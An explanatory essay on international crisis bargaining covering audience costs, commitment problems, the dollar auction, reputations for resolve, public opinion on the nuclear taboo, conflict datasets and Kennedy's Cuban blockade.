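Governments can't usually make such bets, but a leader can make a demand in public. An audience cost is the loss a leader suffers, at home or abroad, for making a threat or demand and then backing down. Suppose A, on the higher rung, publicly demands 0.9 and will suffer an audience cost of 0.5 if it settles for less. War is still worth 0.2 to A, but a share x below 0.9 is now worth only x − 0.5, so A will refuse anything under 0.7. B will still concede up to 1.0. The range has narrowed to between 0.7 and 1.0, which is better for A.

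A benefits only if B gives it nearly everything it asked for. If they settle at 0.75, A incurs the audience cost and is left with 0.25, less than the 0.6 it might have had by quietly splitting the difference. But B has a reason not to stop just short of the demand, because in moving from 0.85 to 0.9, B gives up only 0.05 and A gains 0.55. The two are therefore likely to find a way to agree on 0.9.

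Suppose B makes a vow too, to concede no more than 0.1, with the same audience cost of 0.5 for breaking it. War is worth nothing to B, and conceding a share x above 0.1 now leaves it with 0.5 − x, so it will concede at most 0.5. A won't accept less than 0.7. They will therefore fight a war worth 0.2 to A and nothing to B, although before the vows both would have preferred almost any division of the province.

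| Situation | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower rung, no vows | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Higher rung, no vows | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Higher rung, A vows | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Higher rung, both vow | 0.7 | 0.5 | None |
| Lower rung, A vows | 0.9 | 0.7 | None |

On the lower rung, A's vow alone is enough to cause a war, because A's cost of war there is lower than its audience cost, the embarrassment of breaking the vow. If both sides demand more than they can get, a deal is still possible only if their combined audience costs are lower than their combined costs of war. Climbing can therefore make a vow safer by raising the costs of war. But if leaders also make more and bigger vows as a crisis escalates, they may use up the extra room for a deal.

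Even vows that don't lead to war can hurt both sides. With audience costs of 0.2 each, the higher rung has a range of 0.4 to 0.8. The sides could settle at 0.6, as they might have without any vows, but each would lose 0.2 for breaking its word. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005), in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, find that two negotiators with fairly similar audience costs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by making a high public demand, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had, which is one good reason to negotiate in secret. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (2009), by the same two scholars, shows that public commitments give leverage even when neither side has private information, so vows can hurt both sides even if neither misjudges the other's strength or resolve.

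Two sides can also prevent a settlement by committing themselves before either learns of the other's commitment. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by mail. A signed offer binds the sender at once, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. If both sign before either letter arrives, there is no sale. He also warns that a commitment is a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it.

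An agent that mainly wants the province may well take these risks, since the vow penalises only the settlements the agent likes least. An agent that values options for their own sake would be much more reluctant, as with Kahn's bridge-burning acts.

This reluctance could make a pure option-maximizer easy to exploit. If B knows that A will never give up its freedom to compromise, B can vow first not to compromise and leave A to choose between a bad deal and a war. Two option-maximizers would bargain more safely with each other, because neither would want to make the first vow.

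### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a threat believable. He can tie his hands, for example with a public vow, which will hurt him only if he fails to follow through. Or he can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive from the start whatever happens later.

In the example, only tied hands change the range of settlements. If A spends 0.2 on a mobilisation that doesn't affect its chances in a war, it is 0.2 poorer whether it fights or settles, so it will accept the same settlements as before. The spending can still influence B, because a government that cared little about the province would be unlikely to spend it. Real mobilisations usually cost money and also put an army where it can fight, which may raise A's chance of winning and move the range in its favour.

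In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. Sinking costs is still more attractive to an agent that values its options, because the agent spends money but stays free to back down.

Reiter (2025), in *Untied Hands*, argues that real governments give up credibility to keep their freedom, because they care so much about staying out of what he calls the wrong war. In the book's first chapter, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, he reports that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded so that a member can stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty. He also finds that states don't let computers decide whether to start a war. He allows for exceptions, such as Lyndon Johnson's belief in 1964 that an alliance obliged him to defend South Vietnam.

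Reiter goes further and claims that states since 1945 have never deliberately raised the risk of an accidental war to coerce an opponent. This would mean that Schelling's concept of brinkmanship describes almost nothing states have done in that period. This claim is harder to accept than his point about treaties. A leader can avoid binding himself to a course of action and still put his forces where an officer's mistake could start a war. No such mistake has led to nuclear war, but that doesn't show the risk was negligible.

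### How leaders make threats

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states. They chose the cases most likely to support the theory and examined what the leaders said, what the public wanted and whether the enemy considered either. They found hardly any case in which audience costs mattered much.

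One reason is that leaders rarely make threats that could trap them. They prefer to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", without saying exactly what they will do, when, or in response to what. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises, by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, that found no threat that committed a leader to something he wasn't already committed to. Leaders who issued clear ultimatums had almost always decided to fight anyway. Vague threats are less convincing, but they let a leader find out how far the opponent will go before he decides how far to go himself. They also make it easier to retreat, because he can say that the opponent's move wasn't the kind he had warned about, or that circumstances have changed.

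The Suez crisis of 1956 is a rare case of a clear ultimatum that leaders failed to carry through. After Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, Britain and France gave it 12 hours to pull its forces back and let theirs in. Egypt refused. The two countries bombed its airfields and landed a small force, but stopped a week after the ultimatum, when the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to credit. The case counts against the idea that voters punish empty threats. A few days after the ceasefire, 53 per cent of Britons approved of how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the crisis, and his party won a larger majority at the next election. Many voters seem to have been glad that he dropped a policy they had never liked. In September, 49 per cent had opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum and only 34 per cent had supported it.

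In the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979–81, American voters punished Jimmy Carter, but Snyder and Borghard doubt that his unfulfilled threats were the reason. By January 1980, three months before he threatened force to free the hostages, 58 per cent already thought he should have taken stronger action. He would probably have lost support even if he had made no threats.

Defenders of the theory reply that the best evidence for it can't be observed. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* explains that leaders who expect a heavy penalty for bluffing will rarely bluff, so historians will rarely see the penalty. Snyder and Borghard answer that some leaders do get caught bluffing, and that we can see what happens to them. There are too few cases to settle the matter. But both accounts imply that leaders seldom make clear threats they may not want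 to carry out, so the bargaining range will seldom close because of a deliberate vow.

Surveys avoid this problem because researchers can invent an empty threat. In 2007, the political scientist Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved of an imaginary president who backed down from a threat, even when Tomz accounted for their views on the policy itself. Two years later, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that the penalty was much smaller if the president said that new information had changed his mind. Snyder and Borghard object that a survey draws people's attention to the broken promise, while the news may not.

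A leader who promises to stay on a low rung can also lose a little of his freedom to climb. According to a summary by PoliSciData, Jack Levy and three co-authors found in 2015 that the public punishes leaders who promise to stay out of a conflict and then go in, though less than those who threaten to go in and then stay out.

The political scientist Albert Wolf thinks audience costs helped bring down the Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert, who failed to deliver on his threats in the 2006 Lebanon war. But Olmert stayed in office for more than two years after the war, and corruption investigations forced his resignation. Wolf also offers Barack Obama as a counterexample. Obama drew a "red line" over Syria's chemical weapons and then didn't enforce it, and most of the public approved of that decision.

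Vague language doesn't remove every obstacle to a compromise. Snyder and Borghard find plenty of evidence that people care about national honour, whether or not their leader has made a threat. The British press treated Egypt's seizure of the canal as a blow to national prestige months before the ultimatum. An attack can therefore make a settlement politically harder for a leader who has promised nothing. In the model, this works just like an audience cost, except that the leader didn't choose it, though he may still have some control over its size. *The Power of Compromise* (2020) challenges the common belief that leaders who compromise lose respect at home, and argues that they can reduce the damage by proposing the compromise themselves.

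### Promises that nobody can trust

A deal inside the bargaining range is useless if one side expects the other to break it. Fearon thinks this is the real reason for preventive wars. Suppose the stake is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and A's chance of winning will grow from 0.6 to 0.9 over the next five years. A can promise today that it will never ask for more than 0.6. But in five years it could expect 0.8 from a war, so it will refuse any smaller share and leave B with at most 0.2. B can expect 0.3 by fighting now. Both would prefer a lasting division that gives A 0.6 to a war now, but A has no way to bind its future government to it.

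Climbing to a more dangerous rung can ease this problem too. If war costs each side 0.4, B expects nothing from fighting now and may as well risk trusting A's promise. But climbing can also create new distrust, because forces on high alert may give a large advantage to whoever attacks first. Suppose A would certainly win if it struck first, but would have only a 10 per cent chance if B did. Even with costs of 0.4, A expects 0.6 from striking first, while B expects 0.5 from striking first and so will concede no more than 0.5. No settlement can give both sides as much as they expect from attacking. In general, a settlement is possible only if the first-strike advantage is smaller than the two sides' costs of war combined, so a climb makes room for a deal only if it raises those costs by more than it raises the advantage.

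Peace terms may require one side to give up the weapons it would need to enforce them. Muammar Qaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. Eight years later, Western aircraft helped the rebels who killed him. After that, a government that is losing a war will find it hard to trust a promise of safety. If an attack has killed the enemy's leaders or cut their communications, nobody may be able to make that promise.

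### Growing war aims

Fearon's model fixes the prize at the start, but governments often want more as a war goes on. In June 1950, the United States and its allies went to war to save South Korea from a North Korean invasion. By October they were winning and crossed into the North to unify the country. China then entered the war. The fighting lasted until July 1953 and ended close to where it had begun.

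Larger aims shrink the range because costs in the model are relative to the value of the prize. Suppose the stakes double while the damage from war stays the same. Costs of 0.4 are then only 0.2 of what the sides are fighting over, and the range narrows from 0.2–1.0 to 0.4–0.8. Losses can have a similar effect if a leader who has sent thousands of soldiers to their deaths feels he needs a bigger victory to justify the losses. Climbing may therefore widen the range by raising costs and narrow it by creating ambitions and grievances, and we can't tell from the model which effect will be larger.

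### The dollar auction

Two sides may also keep climbing when the prize is worth less than what they are giving up to win it. The economist Martin Shubik showed how in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971), using an auction for a dollar bill. The highest bidder gets the dollar, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay his bid and gets nothing.

The first bids in an auction for a dollar look like a bargain. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) describes two players after A has bid 95 cents and B has bid a dollar. If A quits, he loses 95 cents. If he bids $1.05 and wins, he loses only 5 cents, so he bids again, and B then reasons the same way. Shubik recommended playing at a party, when spirits are high and nobody stops to calculate until at least two bids have been made. He reported that the two players often paid a total of three to five dollars.

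A player can get caught in the bidding even if he doesn't let past losses sway him. A's next bid adds 10 cents to what he will owe, and it might win him a dollar. That would be a good gamble on any single turn if B were likely to quit, but B faces the same gamble. In the analysis by Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), a bidder who has fallen behind keeps trying to catch up until the gap reaches a certain size, then quits.

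Players who know each other's limits can avoid the trap by reasoning backwards. Suppose each has $2 and they bid in steps of 25 cents. Someone who has bid $1.25 would rather jump to $2, winning the dollar at a net loss of $1, than quit and lose $1.25. A rival who has bid a dollar or less will therefore quit when facing a bid of $1.25, since he could win only by going to $2, which would be no better than quitting. Similarly, someone who has bid 50 cents would rather jump to $1.25 and lose 25 cents than quit and lose 50 cents. So if the first player opens with 50 cents, the second does best by not bidding, and the auction ends after one bid with a 50-cent profit for the first player.

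Governments rarely know each other's limits so exactly, and they have reasons to hide them. But unlike the bidders, they can make a deal. If Shubik's players could stop at 5 and 10 cents and share the dollar, they would have 85 cents to divide. If they stopped at 95 cents and a dollar, they would have a joint loss of 95 cents to divide. Stopping would still be better for the pair than another round of bids, but B would have to compensate A for quitting, and by then B would have no profit to pay A from.

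## How long do the reputational effects of escalation last?

Unlike the bidders at Shubik's party, who may never play again, governments expect to meet in another crisis. A government's neighbours may remember whether it climbed or backed down when they decide how to treat it next time. If that memory faded within a year or two, it would be only a small harm or benefit of climbing. But a permanent memory would make climbing irreversible, even if the government undid every military move.

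Escalation affects a state's reputations for resolve and for restraint. A reputation for resolve is what others believe, from the state's past conduct, about its willingness to fight or run risks. A reputation for restraint is their belief that it will keep its word and stop once it has what it asked for. Bombing the camp may convince the neighbour that the government will fight but is unlikely to keep its promises, while holding back may do the reverse.

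To coerce anyone, a government needs a reputation for both carrying out its threats and stopping when the target complies. Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat also contains a promise. "Close the camps or we will bomb again" works only if the neighbouring state believes that the bombing will stop when the camps close. If it expects bombs either way, it has no reason to close them. A government that keeps escalating can therefore convince everyone that it will carry out its threats and still get no concessions.

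There is some evidence that both reputations matter. In War on the Rocks, the political scientists Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo cite findings that states which honour their alliances attract partners and get better terms, while governments that make concessions to separatists tend to face more challenges. Crescenzi finds that a reputation for conflict makes crises worse, while one for cooperation and reliability makes later cooperation more likely.

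### The dispute over past conduct

American leaders in the Cold War cared a great deal about their country's reputation for resolve. In 1950 Harry Truman said that failing to respond in Korea would be "an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere". Sceptics have since questioned whether other governments pay much attention to such reputations.

Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He drew on psychology, reasoning that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to the other person's character and behaviour they like to circumstances. An enemy is pleased when a government backs down, so it credits the circumstances and doesn't conclude that the government is weak-willed. If the government stands firm, the enemy is annoyed and decides that the government is stubborn. Allies do the opposite, remembering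 retreats and giving little credit for firmness. If Mercer is right, escalating can build a reputation for resolve with an enemy, and backing down doesn't destroy that reputation.

Press examined how German leaders judged British and French threats in the crises of the 1930s, which politicians still cite as proof that backing down invites aggression. He found that the Germans believed the threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. They did not judge the threats by whether Britain and France had kept earlier commitments. In his view, leaders in a crisis consider what the other side can do now and how much it has at stake.

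Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that Press draws too sharp a line between a state's interests and its record. Outsiders can't observe how much a government cares about an island or a province, so they guess partly from what it did last time. They may then talk only about the government's interests and never mention the earlier crisis. They also make this guess before a new crisis begins, while deciding whether to start one, so a historian who reads only the records of the crisis itself could easily miss the influence of the state's past behavior.

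In 1982, Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, thought Britain would not fight for the Falkland Islands because it had preferred deals to force since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently in Rhodesia. Argentine leaders discussed this record before they invaded. After the invasion, they said only that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight for them.

To test the idea more widely, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a data set of 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, which range from threats of force to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one started a dispute with the other. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had recently yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it had used force and won. They also controlled for military strength, alliances, distance, democracy and how many disputes the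 country had recently been in.

A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years. Countries that had no part in the earlier dispute were also more likely to challenge it, but only by about 60 per cent. Giving way over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely. Giving way over something else had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo could not rule out that this effect was due to chance. A country that had not won a fight in ten years was 50 per cent more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before.

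These figures can't fully separate a reputation for weak resolve from weakness itself. A government may give way because its army is in poor shape or its allies are losing interest, and a rival might notice these problems without learning anything from the retreat. Controls for strength and alliances account for only part of this. A sceptic replying to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks accepts that America's record probably has some influence, but argues that the history of American threats does not support intervening in one country to coerce another.

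Even if the whole effect comes from reputation, preventing it may not justify a war. Suppose a state has a 5 per cent chance of a new challenge each year, and backing down doubles this at first. If the extra risk fades evenly over ten years, the state can expect about one additional challenge for every four times it backs down. That is a real harm, but most challenges never become wars. The expected number is higher for territorial challenges. If the normal risk is 1 per cent a year, and backing down raises it fifteenfold before the extra risk fades in the same way, the state can expect about three additional challenges for every four times it backs down.

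### How people judge resolve

Experiments avoid the problem of hidden weakness because researchers invent the countries. Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, ran a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies many features of an imaginary situation to find out which ones affect people's judgements. Americans judging a country's resolve gave considerable weight to its military capabilities, stakes and signals in the current crisis, and also to its past actions. So they used both the evidence that Press considers important and the evidence he thinks leaders ignore. They also saw democracies as less resolved than autocracies, as did a group of elite decision makers. However, judging an invented country in a survey is much easier than judging a real one in a crisis, and people may use the past more readily when a researcher gives them the information.

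A small change in one side's reputation for resolve could also have a large effect on who backs down, because each side reacts to the other. If A comes to think that B is more resolved, A may become less willing to fight. B may notice this and become bolder, which gives A another reason for caution. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* describes this process, and the paper's survey experiment found signs of such reasoning among people with backgrounds close to those of policy elites.

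A leader may be able to get this advantage without climbing. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that foreign governments also learn from how a leader behaves at home, perhaps as much as from past foreign policy. A prime minister who accepts heavy political losses in a domestic fight may look harder to push around abroad. Building a reputation this way could close off fewer options than bombing a camp.

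### The price of a first nuclear use

Using a nuclear weapon would probably convince everyone that a government was willing to run risks. The effect on its reputation for restraint depends on how strongly other people object to nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation can't fully explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The United States did not use one against North Vietnam, or against Iraq in 1991, although neither had nuclear weapons. In her view, leaders came to regard nuclear use as wrong in itself, and this taboo grew stronger over the decades. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo.

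T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), puts more weight on self-interest. He argues that leaders held back partly because they feared for their country's reputation and did not want to set a precedent. Both explanations imply that a country that used nuclear weapons first would face consequences abroad, but these might last longer if they came from moral revulsion than from calculation, since calculations change with circumstances.

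In 2013 Press, Sagan and Valentino published an experiment testing how strongly the public holds the nuclear taboo. About 750 Americans read about a plan to destroy an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria. Roughly one in five preferred a nuclear strike when nuclear and conventional missiles were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Press and colleagues concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, which is evidence against a strong taboo.

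In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) posed a much starker moral choice. In July 2015 they asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war that Iran had started. The president could invade, probably losing 20,000 American soldiers, or try to end the war by bombing an Iranian city. Sixty per cent would approve of a nuclear strike that killed 2 million civilians, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Fewer than half preferred that strike to an invasion, so some people approved of the strike even though they would not have chosen it themselves.

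Some of this support had little to do with saving soldiers. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, describes a version of the scenario that included a peace deal in which Iran's supreme leader would lose political power but remain a spiritual leader. In that version, 40.3 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 civilians, and 41.1 per cent preferred the deal. Preble sees a desire for revenge in these answers. He notes that Iran had attacked first in the scenario, and that Americans might be less willing to support a nuclear strike if their own country had started the war.

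Ordinary polls give very different results. In a UMass Amherst survey, 83 per cent of Americans said that it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated area. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo*, suggest that a plain question brings out people's considered opinions, while a war scenario brings out their emotional attitudes. If so, the polls may be a better guide to how people judge a nuclear strike in a distant war, and the experiments to how they would judge one while their own soldiers were dying.

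Arguments about the future seem to affect public opinion more than arguments about right and wrong. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes a 2025 experiment in which Sagan and Valentino gave Americans arguments for and against a nuclear strike. Most arguments lost their effect when people also heard the other side. The exception was the warning that an American strike would encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons later, perhaps against the United States or its allies. Legal and moral arguments had much less effect. This warning is also about options, because a government that ends the record of non-use makes first use easier for its enemies too.

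Russia's nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine have given researchers reason to check whether the taboo against using nuclear weapons is weakening. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, support among Russians for using nuclear weapons against NATO countries stayed stable after the 2022 invasion. *Investigating the strength of the "nuclear taboo" after Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (2026) repeats older experiments, with 13,200 participants, to test whether the taboo has changed in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India.

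Public attitudes can also influence officials. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees. They were more willing to endorse a first strike on a country without nuclear weapons if the public supported it, and they found another country's nuclear threats more credible if that country's public supported them. A weak taboo at home may therefore make a government's threats more credible while making it look less restrained.

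All these experiments measure whether people would support using a nuclear weapon. They show that a leader could escape punishment at home, but they don't measure how other countries would treat the leader's country afterwards. Iranians, or citizens of a neutral country, might judge the strike on the Iranian city very differently from the Americans in the survey.

### Would the damage be permanent?

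The American public's view of Hiroshima and Nagasaki suggests that judgements of a nuclear attack can become harsher with time. In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombings, but in 2015 only 46 per cent thought they had been right, according to Stanford News. Preble gives a more detailed comparison:

| What Truman should have done | November 1945 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped both bombs, as he did | 53.5% | 28.5% |
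| Used many more before Japan could surrender | 22.7% | 2.9% |
| Demonstrated the bomb over an unpopulated area | 13.8% | 31.6% |
| Used no atomic bombs | 4.5% | 14.4% |

Relations between the United States and Japan recovered quickly after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The two governments signed a security treaty in 1951, six years later. But Japan was under American occupation at the time and feared the Soviet Union, and there had been no record of non-use for the United States to break. A government that used a nuclear weapon today could not count on its relations recovering as quickly.

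Statistics do not show how quickly a reputation for resolve fades. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo gave a retreat full weight in the following year and cut a tenth of that weight each year until it reached zero. This ten-year decline was an assumption they chose in advance, though their results held up with other rates. The Falklands case hints that a reputation can last longer. Costa Méndez was still drawing conclusions from Suez after 26 years, though the more recent deal over Rhodesia may have kept the memory alive. He was wrong, since Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands, so a reputation can apparently outlast the attitudes that created it.

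Replacing a leader who backed down may not do much to repair the country's reputation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found no clear difference between countries where that leader was still in office and countries where the leader had left. Lupton, in *Reputation for Resolve*, argues that leaders acquire reputations of their own, which interact with their country's. These findings are compatible if a new leader inherits the country's record but can gradually change what others expect.

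A change of regime is a bigger break, and Syria offers a rough comparison involving another forbidden weapon. In 2013 Bashar al-Assad's government attacked suburbs of Damascus with the nerve gas sarin, killing more than a thousand people by the American count. The Arab League, which had already suspended Syria over its treatment of protesters, readmitted it in 2023 while Assad was still in power, but the United States and the European Union kept heavy sanctions until rebels overthrew him in December 2024, then lifted most of them within a year. All these governments were responding to the whole civil war, so it is impossible to say how much of their hostility came from the gas attack.

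No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so any claim about the lasting effect of doing so now is an inference. The record of non-use could not be restored, but other governments could still change their opinion of the state that broke it. They might forgive it after a change of regime, or need its help against someone else. They might also stop objecting because several more states had used nuclear weapons, in which case its reputation would have recovered only because the taboo had collapsed.

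The difference between a permanent effect and a long but temporary one matters greatly to a patient agent. The table shows the total discounted loss from a damaged reputation as a multiple of one year's loss at full strength. In the middle column, the loss shrinks each year by a tenth of its original size, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo assumed.

| Discount factor per year | Loss that fades over ten years | Permanent loss |
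|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 5.3 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 5.5 | 1,000 |

A leader who cares mostly about the next year or two can ignore the difference between a permanent loss of reputation and one that fades over ten years. At a discount factor of 0.99, the permanent loss is nearly twenty times as bad. As with the earlier result on reversible moves, a sufficiently patient agent can disregard any loss that is sure to fade. If the agent is unsure whether the loss will fade, even a small chance that it is permanent may account for most of the expected harm. At 0.99, a 10 per cent chance of permanent damage is about twice as bad as the certainty of a loss that fades over ten years.

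### How a reputation changes the options themselves

A government can use an offer or a threat only if somebody believes it. Suppose A and B, from the bargaining model, are on the lower rung, where A will accept no less than 0.5 of the province and B will concede up to 0.7. Now let q be the chance, in B's opinion, that A will accept the deal and then seize the rest. A settlement that gives A a share x is worth only (1 − q)(1 − x) to B, which can still expect 0.3 from war. B will therefore concede at most:

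1 − 0.3/(1 − q)

If q is 0.2, B's limit falls from 0.7 to 0.625. If q is above 0.4, the limit is below the least A will accept, so no deal is possible. Even if A intends to keep its word, it has lost the option of a settlement because B doesn't believe it.

A reputation for too little resolve can also prevent a deal. If A backed down last year, B may refuse to offer more than 0.35 because it thinks A would now settle for 0.3. A would rather fight than accept that offer, so the two may go to war even though both would have preferred to settle at 0.6. Climbing might correct B's mistake, but it would not help A if it also raised q above 0.4.

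An agent that counts only its troops, weapons and possible moves will miss these changes. In a Markov decision process, what others believe is part of the state. A government that climbs five rungs and comes back down may have the same troops in the same places as before, yet be in a different state with different options. The government with the ruined border post could recall its bombers in an afternoon, but it might have to keep its word for years before its neighbour would accept another promise.

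## How often do states climb back down?

Most clashes between governments stop short of war, so at least one side usually pulls back. Gibler and Miller (2023), in *Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Data Set*, count 1,881 confrontations from 1816 to 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another. The table sorts them by the most serious action that either side took.

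| Most serious action | Confrontations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of force | 62 | 3% |
| Display of force, such as mobilising troops | 591 | 31% |
| Use of force short of war, such as a raid or a blockade | 1,126 | 60% |
| War | 102 | 5% |

No soldier died in battle in 1,303 of these confrontations, more than two-thirds of the total. Even when a state used force, only about one confrontation in twelve became a war. But *Uncertainty*, an online chapter by milesdwilliams15, finds that nearly a quarter of new disputes became wars in the worst decade, while far fewer did in many others.

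Researchers count only open threats by governments, so a private warning that succeeds at once may leave no record. The small number of recorded confrontations that stopped at threats therefore doesn't show that threats rarely work. Researchers also leave out all quarrels in which nobody mentioned force, so their data cover almost nothing on the lowest rungs of the ladder.

The results also depend on how disputes are counted. The older and more widely used dataset, the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, covers the same years but contains 2,436 disputes, according to peacesciencer's *cow_mid_disps*, a guide to the data. Gibler and Miller built their own version after finding thousands of errors in it, including 19 disputes with no source. Their codebook, the International Conflict Data Project's *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (2023),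 warns against treating the four levels as a true scale. For example, a blockade ranks above a mobilisation, although calling up a million soldiers may well bring war closer.

The table also doesn't show how the two sides came down. The codebook advises caution with the labels for who won, yielded or compromised, because researchers applied them inconsistently. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used such labels to find that countries that yield face more challenges, so their figures may be less exact than they look.

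A second group of researchers, the International Crisis Behavior Project, defines a crisis by what leaders believed. A government is in a crisis when it sees a threat to its basic values, has limited time to respond and thinks fighting has become more likely. *Version 16* of the project's data lists 512 such crises between 1918 and 2021. An earlier study of crises up to 1994 found 109 in which one government thought it was in a crisis and its adversary did not, so a side may well escalate without knowing it.

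### Who decides to climb

Governments choose when to climb, so these counts don't show that a government that bombs a camp has roughly a one in twelve chance of starting a war. A government that expects a raid to start a war it can't stop will often decide against the raid, which then never appears in the counts. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, note that a state that starts a crisis has already taken its opponent's known military strength into account.

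Suppose 1,000 governments each have a quarrel with a neighbour. A confrontation would carry a 2 per cent risk of war in half of the quarrels and a 40 per cent risk in the other half. Every government in a safe quarrel goes ahead, while nine in ten of those in dangerous quarrels recognise the danger and hold back. The result is 550 confrontations and about 30 wars, a rate of 5.5 per cent, which is close to the historical rate. If all 1,000 governments had gone ahead, there would have been 210 wars. A government in a dangerous quarrel that went ahead because the historical record seemed reassuring would therefore face a 40 per cent risk of war.

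Selection can also make the upper rungs look more dangerous than they are. If governments reach them mainly in quarrels so bitter that war was likely anyway, those quarrels partly explain the high rate of war there. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the counts show little beyond the fact that coming down is common among states that chose to go up.

Beardsley and colleagues studied the opening moves of 300 crises between 1963 and 2019. Governments were more likely to answer a non-violent challenge without violence if the challenger spent heavily on its military or had many allies. This fits the argument that a strong state can do more on the low rungs without having to climb. But the data supported only five of the paper's 18 predictions, and the pattern had prominent exceptions, such as Georgia, which mobilised against a far stronger Russia in 2008.

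### Which moves prolong a crisis?

Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Escalation?*, measured escalation without deciding in advance which moves are aggressive. They divided written histories of 475 crises into steps of about one sentence each. Trained readers and a language model recorded what each government did at every step, using 140 categories of behaviour and detail. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict how many steps of a crisis remained, and tested it on crises not used in training. If the model predicted a longer crisis after a move, they counted the move as escalatory.

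Threats, ultimatums, mobilisations, weapons tests and new military alliances usually meant that a crisis would continue for some time, even though most people would call an alliance cooperative. Retreats, surrenders and large gains of territory came shortly before the end, and battles and attacks did too, to a lesser degree. Douglass and colleagues think this fits the bargaining theory of war, because both sides learn from fighting who is likely to win, while a new alliance makes that harder to judge.

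These results are weak support for attacking early. Douglass and colleagues stress that their findings are correlations, and a battle may come near the end because governments fight after everything else has failed. A crisis also counts as short if one side quickly conquers the other, although the loser has hardly any options left. And because each step is a sentence in a historian's account, a six-month siege covered in one line looks brief.

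Mazarr and colleagues list 15 questions for planners to consider about any proposed American move. They don't think the answers can produce a single number for the risk. Many of the questions are about how the rival will see the move, for example as the start of a larger attack, a threat to its leaders or a way to disarm its nuclear forces, and few are about how violent it is. Two are directly about options: whether the move would leave the rival unable to reach its goals without escalating, and whether it suggests that the United States is now less willing to compromise. By these standards, a small strike on a command post could be riskier than a large one on a supply depot.

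Judgements like these are easier to follow in individual crises than in totals. But none of the few crises between nuclear-armed states has led to a nuclear exchange, so the historical evidence on de-escalation covers only the rungs below that point.

### A blockade that left other moves open

On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba that could reach Washington. His advisers debated bombing the missile sites, invading the island or blockading it. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and bombing would kill Soviet soldiers, making it much harder for the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to back down.

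Kennedy chose the blockade partly because he could still bomb or invade a few days later. The blockade also let Khrushchev order his ships to stop before anyone had fired, a choice that an air strike would have taken away.

Kennedy gave up surprise when he announced the blockade on 22 October, and the blockade did nothing about the missiles already in Cuba, which Soviet crews went on preparing for use. He could still bomb the sites, but doing so became more dangerous each day. He was right to think that the blockade kept more choices open than an air strike would have, but he couldn't have waited indefinitely.

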